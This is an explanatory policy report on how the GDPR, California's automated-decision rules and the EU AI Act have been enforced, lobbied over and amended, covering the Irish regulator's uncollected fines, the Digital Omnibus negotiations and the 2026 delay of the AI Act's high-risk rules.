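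Narrowing the rules had some merit, since even the person who wrote Proposition 24 considered the first draft of the rules too broad, but it removed protection from many people. A program that scores job applicants can decide in practice who gets an interview, even when a manager approves the list. The final rules partly address this by exempting an employer only if a manager understands the program's output, considers other information and has the authority to change the decision. But an applicant will find it hard to tell how carefully a manager looked.

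California gave final approval to these privacy regulations in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025). Companies already using automated systems for important decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on those systems, and the first cybersecurity audit reports are due in 2028.

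The ballot measure's limits on amendment could not prevent the narrowing because the agency, not the legislature, wrote the rules. Opponents needed three of the board's five votes, whereas changing the law itself would have required majorities in both chambers, the governor's signature and probably a court's approval. A future board could narrow the rules again or restore what the 2025 board removed. A new governor takes office in January 2027, a few days after the duties on automated decisions begin, and will control appointments to two of the board's five seats.

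## The General Data Protection Regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is broader than the laws of Illinois and California. It covers nearly every organisation that handles information about people in Europe. Legislators adopted it in 2016, it began to apply on 25 May 2018, and its text had not been amended by late 2025. But enforcement against large technology companies has been weak. Cases take years, and the companies have paid only a tiny part of their fines.

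The regulation defines personal data as any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A name counts, and so can a phone's location history. An organisation may use such data only on one of six legal grounds. One is consent, and another is legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without consent if it has a genuine need, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh that need. People can ask to see their data, correct it or have it deleted. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €20 million if that is more.

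### Lobbying before the law passed

The Commission proposed the regulation in January 2012, and members of the European Parliament submitted almost 4,000 amendments. In early 2013 a volunteer website called LobbyPlag found passages in some of the amendments that matched papers from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce word for word.

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from large American technology companies. The following March, Parliament adopted a strict version of the law by 621 votes to 10. The Commission had proposed fines of up to 2% of turnover, and the final law raised the limit to 4%. These events fit well with Culpepper's theory that business loses when public attention is high.

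Companies did better on details that got less attention. The Commission had wanted every company with at least 250 employees to appoint a data protection officer, who checks that the company follows the law. Under the final text, a company needs one mainly if its core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large amounts of sensitive data.

### One lead authority for each company

Companies also wanted to deal with one regulator instead of 27, and the Commission agreed. Under the "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads on cross-border cases. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and X have their main EU bases in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads on their cross-border cases.

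If someone in Vienna complains about Instagram, the Austrian authority passes the complaint to the Irish authority, which investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They can object to the draft. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, votes on the dispute, and the Irish authority must follow the result.

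The board has made some Irish decisions much stricter. On the day the GDPR began to apply, the Vienna campaign group noyb filed complaints about Meta's Facebook and Instagram. In its draft decisions, the Irish authority accepted Meta's argument that personalised advertising was part of its contract with users, and proposed fines of at most €59 million for other failings. The board rejected the argument, and the fines announced in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints, came to €390 million. The Irish authority had also not wanted to fine Meta for transferring Europeans' data to the United States, but later in 2023 the board insisted. The fine was €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR penalty up to the end of 2025.

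### Four billion euros in fines and twenty million collected

The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,160 new cases, 45% more than in 2024. These include requests for advice as well as complaints. The authority concluded 208 cross-border complaints and issued final decisions in four large inquiries, all of which ended in fines. The fines totalled €530.8 million. TikTok was fined €530 million for transferring users' data to China, and three Irish public bodies were fined the rest. All the national authorities together imposed €1.15 billion that year, according to MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*, so the TikTok decision made up almost half of the European total.

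Using data protection authorities' own statistics, noyb calculated that only 1.3% of the cases before them between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. Many complaints concern something like a late reply to a request for data, which an authority can settle with a letter, so the low rate does not prove that the authorities are lenient.

The amount collected in fines is a clearer sign of weakness. The table's figures come from The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026).

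| Year of the Irish decision | Fines imposed | Collected by January 2026 | Share collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 | 10% |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million | 1.7% |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 | 0.05% |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 | 0.09% |

Since 2018 the Irish authority has imposed €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. Delaying payment benefits a company even if it eventually loses. If Meta delays paying a €1.2 billion fine for three years and invests the money at 3%, it earns about €111 million, enough to cover substantial legal costs unless a court adds interest to the fine.

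### The Irish authority's defence

The authority says the fines remain unpaid because it has no power to collect them sooner. Under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection until the court has ruled, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Decisions*. In January 2026, the authority added that many of the fines depended on a single case brought by WhatsApp, Waterford News reported in *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*. This answers well the charge that the authority failed to chase the money, but it also makes Irish legislators partly responsible for the delay, since they could have made fines payable during an appeal. France's highest administrative court upheld a €100 million fine on Google under separate rules on cookies about fourteen months after the French authority imposed it.

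Appeals do not explain why inquiries take years to reach a decision. The inquiry numbers in the Data Protection Commission's *Fines* appear to give the year and month in which each inquiry opened. If so, the four inquiries that ended in 2025 took about five years on average. The inquiry into TikTok was the quickest, at three years and seven months, while one into the University of Limerick took almost six and a half years. The university has no lobbyists in Brussels, and no other country's authority had to approve the decision. This suggests that the Commission is slow with everyone, perhaps because it has too few investigators or very cautious procedures. It also counts against the theory that the Commission delays cases to protect technology companies.

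The authority had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29 million for the year, about what Meta takes in in two hours. It does not keep the fines it imposes. It also reported that more companies were going to court over its cross-border inquiries, both when it opened them and when it concluded them.

Critics suspect that Ireland is reluctant to upset companies that employ many people there and pay a large share of its corporation tax. They pointed out that in 2025 the government chose Niamh Sweeney, a former lobbyist for Facebook and WhatsApp, as one of the authority's three commissioners. The suspicion is reasonable, but the authority has not left these companies alone since 2021. By February 2026 it had five active inquiries into X, and others into TikTok, Google and Meta, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026). It can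 also get results without a fine. In August 2024 it took X to court for using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using the posts it had already collected.

The EU adopted a separate regulation on cross-border procedure in November 2025 to speed up such cases. It applies from April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to send its draft decision to the others, with up to 12 more for complex cases. All authorities will also use the same test to decide whether a complaint is admissible. The deadlines would have helped with noyb's 2018 complaints, but they don't apply to appeals in national courts, where most of the €4 billion is held up.

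### What has protected the text

Later majorities can change or repeal ordinary EU laws, but Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to the protection of their personal data and requires an independent authority to oversee compliance. The Charter has the same legal rank as the EU's treaties, so changing it would require the agreement of all 27 member countries.

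The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can annul any EU law that violates the Charter. In 2014 it struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications. In 2015 and 2020 it struck down two decisions that allowed companies to send data to the United States, in cases that began with complaints by Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who later founded noyb. Even if a majority votes to weaken the law, the court may strike down the change under the Charter, just as a court may strike down a change that violates the amendment limits in California's Proposition 24.

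The protection has gaps because Article 8 is short. It does not define personal data, and it allows processing with consent "or some other legitimate basis laid down by law", which lets legislators add grounds. The court does not always favour a broad reading. In September 2025 it ruled that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each name and someone else keeps the key, may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone.

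The Charter also protects the enforcers. The Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early. The director of the American Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has no such protection. But European governments still choose the commissioners and set their budgets.

Under the GDPR, people can ask a non-profit group such as noyb to complain on their behalf, so a case can begin without an official deciding to start one. They can also sue for damages, but unlike in Illinois, they must prove they suffered harm. European law firms have therefore had less to gain from privacy cases, and less reason to defend the law.

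Policy feedback theory suggests that compliance staff would defend the GDPR. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) estimated in 2019 that 500,000 European organisations had registered a data protection officer. Yet when the Commission proposed changes in 2025, the IAPP considered them a response to long-standing demands from the sector, according to Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework*. Privacy officers probably expect to keep their jobs under a simpler law, and many of them advise the companies that want the law simplified.

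### The Commission's proposal of November 2025

On 19 November 2025, two days after the Council approved the new deadlines for enforcement, the Commission proposed to amend the GDPR itself. Its proposal, the Digital Omnibus, came as two bills, one on data and one on the EU's AI Act. Legislators had passed the AI bill by July 2026, but the data bill is still under negotiation.

There was a serious case for reopening the law. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) estimated that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20%. Small organisations also have to work out what general terms such as "legitimate interest" mean for them, often without a lawyer. But the Commission's most important changes did little to help these organisations.

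One proposed change was a narrower definition of personal data. Suppose an advertising company holds the browsing history of a person it knows only as user 7143, while another company can link that number to a name. Under the proposal, the history would not be personal data for the advertising company if the company itself had no reasonable means of identifying the person. Most of the GDPR would then no longer apply to what it did with the data. The Commission presented this as a clarification that followed the court's 2025 ruling.

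The technologist Robin Berjon objected that the data could pass from broker to broker until it reached someone able to identify the people in it. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, he points to the use of advertising data to track soldiers and political leaders. He also cites the Commission's estimate that all its omnibus packages together would save less than €12 billion a year, about 0.07% of the EU's GDP. In his view, large American companies would gain most from the vaguer rules because they can afford the legal advice.

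The bill's second important change would write into the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interest when they use personal data to develop and run AI systems. A new exception would cover sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

### What the governments accepted and rejected

The narrower definition of personal data met resistance from the start. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a joint opinion of the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, supported simplification in general but raised serious concerns. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". National governments had already dropped the definition from a leaked draft in February 2026. A study for the Parliament found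 that month that the proposals tended to weaken data protection, according to Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of “deregulation”*.

Agreement on the rest took another eight months. In June the Council's presidency withdrew a draft because too few governments supported it (Tar, 2026, *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*). Ireland took over the presidency in July and secured a common position on 21 October.

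| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Not personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person | Keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation |
| Ordinary personal data in AI | Companies may rely on legitimate interest | Accept, with a reference to people's existing right to object |
| Sensitive data in AI | New exception | Accept, with more safeguards |
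| Cookies | Websites must respect a choice made once in the browser | Reject, but require consent for fewer kinds of cookie |
| Reports of security incidents | One EU portal | National entry points |

Companies therefore failed to get the change that would have removed the most data from the law's scope, but they got much of what they wanted on AI. Sources disagree on how much the new article on AI would change. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems called it a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group reads it as presuming that an AI company's interests outweigh people's rights, even for chats and posts that are decades old. *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German AI site KIberblick, is calmer, explaining that AI companies often rely on legitimate interest already and that the article would settle a legal dispute in their favour.

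The European Data Protection Board had already accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest could justify AI training, after a case-by-case assessment. The new article refers to the same ground, which includes weighing the company's interest against those of the people affected. If authorities and courts keep weighing these interests, the change will be modest. If they treat the article as having decided the matter, noyb will be largely right, and a broad definition of personal data will do little to protect someone whose old posts end up in a chatbot's training data.

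Keeping the old text on cookies was a defeat for privacy groups, because the browser setting was the only part of the omnibus they had welcomed. Berjon considers the setting a model of good simplification, but Germany and France opposed it, warning that it would harm the European economy (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The omnibus would have stopped websites from asking again for at least six months after a person made a choice, and the Council would shorten this to four months. The governments also kept cookies outside the one-stop shop by leaving them under a separate directive, so the French authority can keep fining companies based in Ireland.

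Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Rudl reports that Germany had wanted an impact assessment first and thought that even four months was too long. Germany was therefore not voting for stricter privacy, and noyb counts it among the supporters of the AI article.

Business groups were unhappy too. The technology industry association CCIA Europe, whose members include Google and Amazon, had originally asked for a "more ambitious, all-encompassing review". In June 2026 Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main employers' confederation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the governments' draft at the time had abandoned simplification and would leave companies less certain about the rules. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) quotes BusinessEurope's Martynas Barysas as saying that the wider effort to cut burdens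 was "drowning in the inertia" of technical talks. *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, describes the same effort as deregulation based on weak evidence and a rushed process. Both sides had an interest in asking for more before the final negotiations, so their complaints do not show that the result was balanced.

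### Parliament in December 2026

The Parliament had not adopted a position by early December, so negotiations with the Council could not begin. Its civil liberties and industry committees share the bill. Andrews reports in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* that members at a January hearing questioned whether the bill would make the law clearer and how far American technology companies had influenced it.

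In February the industry committee chose Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the centre-right EPP who used to lobby for Meta, to lead its work on the bill. Transparency International EU and other groups asked the committee in a letter to withdraw the appointment (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*). Yet the joint draft that negotiators from the industry and civil liberties committees published on 25 June largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Salla needed the civil liberties committee's agreement, which probably limited what any one negotiator could change.

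Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The campaign group noyb graded them all, and its *Ranking* (2026) concludes that the EPP was pushing hardest to weaken privacy. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, on noyb's website, scores 248 of the EPP's amendments as reducing privacy and 24 as increasing it, compared with 8 and 25 for the Greens. Because noyb opposes the bill and one amendment can matter more than fifty others, the scores are a better guide to each group's direction than to its likely effect on the law.

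The EPP could try to pass a weaker text with parties to its right, as it did with the sustainability directives in November 2025. But on 7 December, Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported that divisions inside the EPP had paused talks in the Parliament. Rudl and KIberblick had both reported in October that the Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027, but the pause may delay this.

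### Why enforcement gave way more easily than the text

The GDPR's core text has so far been much harder to change than its enforcement has been to slow. An amendment has to pass every stage of EU lawmaking and could still be annulled by the Court of Justice, while a company can postpone a fine just by appealing. Ten years after adoption, the definition of personal data is unchanged and EU governments want to keep it, but 99.5% of the Irish fines remain uncollected.

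It is less clear that lobbying caused the slow enforcement. Companies have a legal right to appeal, and the Irish authority took even longer over a university and a Dublin education board than over TikTok. Companies asked for a single lead regulator before the law passed, but the Commission had its own good reasons for wanting one. The text is also not safe yet. A majority in the Parliament could still revive the narrower definition, and the AI article could weaken the law considerably without changing the definition.

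Weak enforcement may have helped protect the GDPR's text, because most fines have so far cost companies little beyond legal fees. In Illinois, companies pressed for amendments once lawsuits had become expensive. If the courts uphold even half of the outstanding €4 billion in fines, large technology companies will have a much stronger reason to seek changes to the GDPR.

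## The EU AI Act from adoption to its first rewriting

The Commission published its bill to amend the AI Act in November 2025, on the same day as its GDPR bill, but legislators finished the AI bill much sooner. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the act's main rules on high-risk AI were due to apply, and postponed those rules by sixteen months. The Parliament and the Council rejected some of the other cuts the Commission wanted and added a ban of their own.

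### What the act requires and when it was due to apply

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and makes companies tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at certain AI-generated images. Most other AI, such as spam filters, faces no new duties. General-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, have separate rules.

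The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to start in stages. Most of the dates below appear in *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) by KAN, a German body that follows workplace safety standards, and most of the examples appear in the European Commission's *AI Act*.

| Rules | Examples | Original start |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
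| General-purpose AI models | The models behind chatbots | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency | Telling people they are talking to a chatbot, labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in listed areas | Sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Robot-assisted surgery, lifts, toys | 2 August 2027 |

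An AI system counts as high-risk if people use it in a sensitive area that the act lists, such as hiring or credit, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The company that develops the system, called the provider, must look for risks and reduce them, check its data for bias, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before sale, the provider must show that the system meets these requirements. In most of the listed areas, the provider may assess this itself.

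A provider may also decide that its system is not high-risk even though people use it in a listed area, for example because it only sorts incoming files. The provider must then write down its reasons and register the system in a public EU database. Without the database, outsiders could not easily find out which companies had exempted themselves.

### Lobbying over general-purpose models in 2023

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI and had no rules for models that people could put to almost any use. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Council adopted its position six days later and the Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online, a database of information on the EU. The Parliament wanted developers of such models to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy before releasing them.

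In June 2023, *Time* magazine revealed a 2022 paper in which OpenAI told the Commission that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he took the remark back within days. At the end of June, more than 150 executives from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus warned in an open letter that the Parliament's draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023, including 84 with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society groups.

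Governments threatened the rules more than any company could. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, instead of binding law for developers of general-purpose models. France and Germany each had a promising start-up to protect, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, and he campaigned against the Parliament's draft.

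Negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December after three days of talks. It requires all providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and give technical information to companies that build on the models, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under the act, a model is presumed to be among the most powerful if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

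Binding rules therefore survived a campaign that included the governments of the EU's three largest countries, while ChatGPT was constantly in the news. But the rules for most models were lighter than the Parliament had wanted. Less than three months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. This annoyed members of the Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would help European companies compete with American ones.

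### The code of practice

The act describes the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, so the Commission appointed independent experts to turn them into a code of practice. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the law, while others have to show this in some other way.

About a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment on the drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, complained that model developers also got their own workshops with the experts. Campaigners objected when the third draft, in March 2025, made it optional to examine some risks to fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination. Publishers and artists considered the copyright chapter too weak. The American government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to oppose the code.

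The code was due in May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began. Signatories must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code, which made it harder for Meta to argue that nobody could comply with it. The code also gave the signatories a fairly clear account of what the Commission would accept.

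### Why the standards for high-risk AI were late

Providers of high-risk systems were waiting for harmonised standards. In May 2023 the Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards by April 2025 on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. They gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in 2021.

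National standards bodies send the committee's delegates, and most of the experts' employers pay for their time. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory published a study of 143 members it could identify. Just over half worked for companies or consultancies, including several large American technology companies. Consumer groups, trade unions and other civil society organisations had far fewer members. Following the drafts takes years of meetings, and few of these organisations can spare an expert for that long.

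The timetable was unrealistic from the start. European standards commonly take about three years to develop, and the Commission requested them a year before legislators finished the act, so the experts had to start work on requirements that were still changing.

The subject was also unusual for a standards committee. Engineers can calculate whether a lift cable will hold, but there is no agreed measure of how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. Adopting existing international standards on AI would have saved time, but they mainly help an organisation manage its own risks, while the EU act is meant to protect other people from the organisation's systems. The need for consensus slowed the work further, since a few determined delegations can hold up a text.

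By the autumn of 2025 the committee was months past its deadline, and CEN and CENELEC allowed it to skip a final vote on some standards. The first draft standard written to support the act, on quality management, went out for public comment at the end of October, nine months before the first high-risk rules were due to apply.

Companies with experts on the committee stood to gain from the delay, but no good public evidence shows that they caused it. The early request, the difficult subject and the consensus rule are enough to explain the delay.

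National governments were late as well. They had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their national contact point for enforcement. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese business news report that cites a briefing by the Parliament's research service.

### From "no pause" to a proposed delay

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, among them Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the act's main duties for two years. They wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models too. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, answered on 4 July that there would be no pause and no grace period. Mistral announced a week after the request that it would sign the code of practice for general-purpose models.

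The Commission was less firm than that sounded. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, had said in June that she would not rule out postponing parts of the act if the standards were not ready. Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause that month, and in September Mario Draghi asked the Commission to delay the high-risk rules.

In a public consultation that autumn, CCIA Europe and DigitalEurope, trade associations that both represent large American technology companies, asked for at least twelve months between the publication of standards or similar guidance and the start of the duties. Meta wanted the Commission to pause the act's implementation and enforcement altogether.

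On 19 November the Commission proposed delaying the duties until after it had confirmed that standards or other adequate guidance existed. The duties would then start six months later for the listed areas (by 2 December 2027 at the latest) and twelve months later for regulated products (by 2 August 2028 at the latest). The same bill contained cuts that had little to do with standards, and the Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment of it.

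### What the Parliament and the Council changed

The Council and the Parliament both adopted their positions in March 2026, and their negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes what each institution had wanted for most of the changes.

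| Rule | Result | What the new law does | What the Commission had proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in listed areas | Delayed | Moves the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 | A start date that depended on standards |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Delayed | Moves the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 | A start date that depended on standards |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Delayed | Gives systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 | Until 2 February 2027 |
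| AI in machinery | Narrowed | Moves most requirements to the EU's separate law on machinery | No such move |
| Staff training in AI | Narrowed | Employers must support AI literacy but need not guarantee any level of it | No duty on employers |
| Use of sensitive data to find bias | Narrowed | Extends an exception from providers of high-risk AI to other AI companies and users, if "strictly necessary" | The same extension, if "necessary" |
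| Register of self-exempted systems | Kept | Keeps registration but asks for less information | No registration |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Tightened | Bans such systems from 2 December 2026 | No ban |
| AI Office | Tightened | Puts more AI systems under its supervision and specifies its powers | A smaller extension |

Legislators replaced the Commission's flexible start dates with fixed ones, choosing the latest dates the Commission had proposed. Companies can now plan with more certainty, and nobody can postpone the duties further by slowing down the standards committee. But the duties will not start sooner if the committee finishes early.

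The register is the clearest case of legislators refusing a cut. DigitalEurope had asked the Commission to abolish registration of AI systems entirely. The Commission proposed abolishing it only for systems whose providers had exempted themselves, arguably where registration mattered most. Cooley, an American law firm, reports that both the Parliament and the Council rejected the proposal.

The ban on "nudifier" apps shows that opening a law to weaken it can also let others strengthen it. In January 2026, while the bill was before both institutions, users of Elon Musk's platform X were producing sexualised images of women and children with its chatbot, Grok. Regulators in several countries opened investigations. In March, both institutions added a ban to their positions. The ban also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.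 Companies had little chance of resisting a new rule during a scandal, as Culpepper would expect.

The Parliament was sometimes the more lenient institution. It wanted to treat all the regulated products as the final law treats machinery, which would have taken AI in medical devices, toys and lifts out of most of the act. The Commission now has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028, so how much protection is lost depends on those requirements. It must also decide by August 2027 which of the act's duties other products can skip because their own laws already give equal protection. Manufacturers can lobby the Commission over both decisions. The Parliament or the Council can block either one, but only by objecting within a few months.

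### A delay that becomes permanent for some systems

Under Article 111 of the act, a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The 2024 act set this cut-off at 2 August 2026, but it now moves with the start of the rules, so some of the postponed duties may never apply to systems that companies sell in the meantime.

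If a company first sells a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027, the program may now never have to meet the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to meet all of them from its first day on sale. The company can also keep selling new copies after December 2027, as long as the design stays the same. For AI built into products, the cut-off for this exemption appears to have moved by two years, from August 2026 to August 2028, although the duties themselves were delayed by only one year.

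How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Companies update AI software often, and a strict authority could decide that a new underlying model brings the program within the rules, while a lenient one could leave the program outside them for many years.

Systems meant for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. This date was already in the 2024 act, as the old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* confirms, and it appeared in a White & Case timeline (2024). Cooley mistakenly lists it as a four-year extension granted in 2026. The 2026 amendment did increase the number of systems that can wait until then. A welfare office that buys a newly released program in 2027 may now have until 2030 to comply, whereas under the old cut-off it would have had no extra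 time.

### What the lobbying evidence shows

The most detailed evidence of lobbying is Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026). The two groups compared eight proposals from the Digital Omnibus, five on privacy law and three on the AI Act, with papers from technology companies and their associations. They found similar industry demands for seven of the proposals and attributed the eighth, on automated decisions, mainly to insurers.

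The three AI Act proposals had different outcomes. Companies got the delay, but not the link to standards that CCIA Europe and DigitalEurope had asked for. They got wider permission to use sensitive data to detect bias, which Google had requested, but under a stricter test than the Commission had proposed. They did not get the register removed. Governments have also rejected the GDPR bill's narrower definition of personal data. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what the Commission proposed than of what became law.

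A match between a demand and a proposal does not prove that the demand caused the proposal. Several governments also wanted to delay the high-risk rules, and anyone could see that the standards were missing. Virkkunen had mentioned a possible delay months before the consultation, so some companies may have asked for what they already expected to get. The two groups also started from the Commission's proposals and looked for matching demands, so they probably missed demands that matched no proposal. Their method also allows loose matches. They list Meta's request to pause enforcement of the whole act beside the proposed delay, although the Commission proposed far less.

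A better test would compare how often the Commission granted requests from companies and from everyone else, across all requests in the consultation. Yackee and Yackee did something similar for American federal rules. Copied wording, like the passages LobbyPlag found in amendments to the GDPR, would also be stronger evidence than a shared position.

Spending figures are even harder to connect to a particular law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimate that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. That total covers hundreds of companies and associations and all the EU laws they lobby on, including those on competition, online platforms and privacy. Corporate Europe Observatory put the combined spending of the ten biggest spenders at about €49 million in 2025. Neither figure shows how much was spent on the AI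 Act. Both rely on what organisations declare in the EU's lobbying register, so some of the growth may reflect more registrations or fuller declarations.

The two groups report that Meta met members of the Parliament from parties to the right of the EPP 38 times between the 2024 election and January 2026, compared with once in the whole previous five-year term. These parties gained seats in 2024, but far too few to explain the increase. Meta had evidently concluded that their votes could now be decisive on a law, as they had been on the sustainability directives.

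### Missing standards or political pressure

Legislators used the regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give reasons for a law, to explain the delay. They wrote that standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which made compliance more expensive than they had expected. Outsiders could confirm that both were late. Without the delay, a small company selling exam software in August 2026 would have had to decide what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and in many countries it would have had no working authority to ask.

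Critics see a retreat under pressure from technology companies and the Trump administration, which had attacked European digital rules throughout 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl call delay a familiar lobbying tactic that gives the industry time to weaken the act further. The Commission had other options. Companies can comply without harmonised standards, and the act lets the Commission write technical specifications itself if the standards do not arrive. It could also have postponed only the duties that most needed a standard, such as testing for accuracy, while leaving simpler ones, such as record-keeping, on schedule.

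The missing standards justify a delay of about a year, but they do not explain the rest of the bill, including the cuts to staff training and the register, which did not depend on standards. Putting those cuts in the same bill as the delay put pressure on anyone who objected to them, because without a deal by 2 August 2026 the high-risk rules would have started without standards. Legislators also attached no conditions to the extra time. In 2023, by contrast, they gave medical device makers more time only if they had applied for a new certificate.

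The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo has nearly the opposite complaint. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave Brussels more time, while the act still overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Much of the text supports the claim that little has changed. Apart from the special treatment of machinery and some relief for smaller companies, the requirements for risk management, data quality and human oversight are nearly the same as in 2024, and companies that found them excessive then will still do so in 2027. But the delay is more than cosmetic, because it could permanently exempt a program used to rank job applicants.

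### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for the most powerful AI models kept their dates. The bans and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force throughout, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes began on 2 August 2026 as planned. On the same day, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce the rules for them. It can examine a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

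The office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the requests went to more than thirty companies but dates them to 1 September. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, is probably more reliable on the date. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

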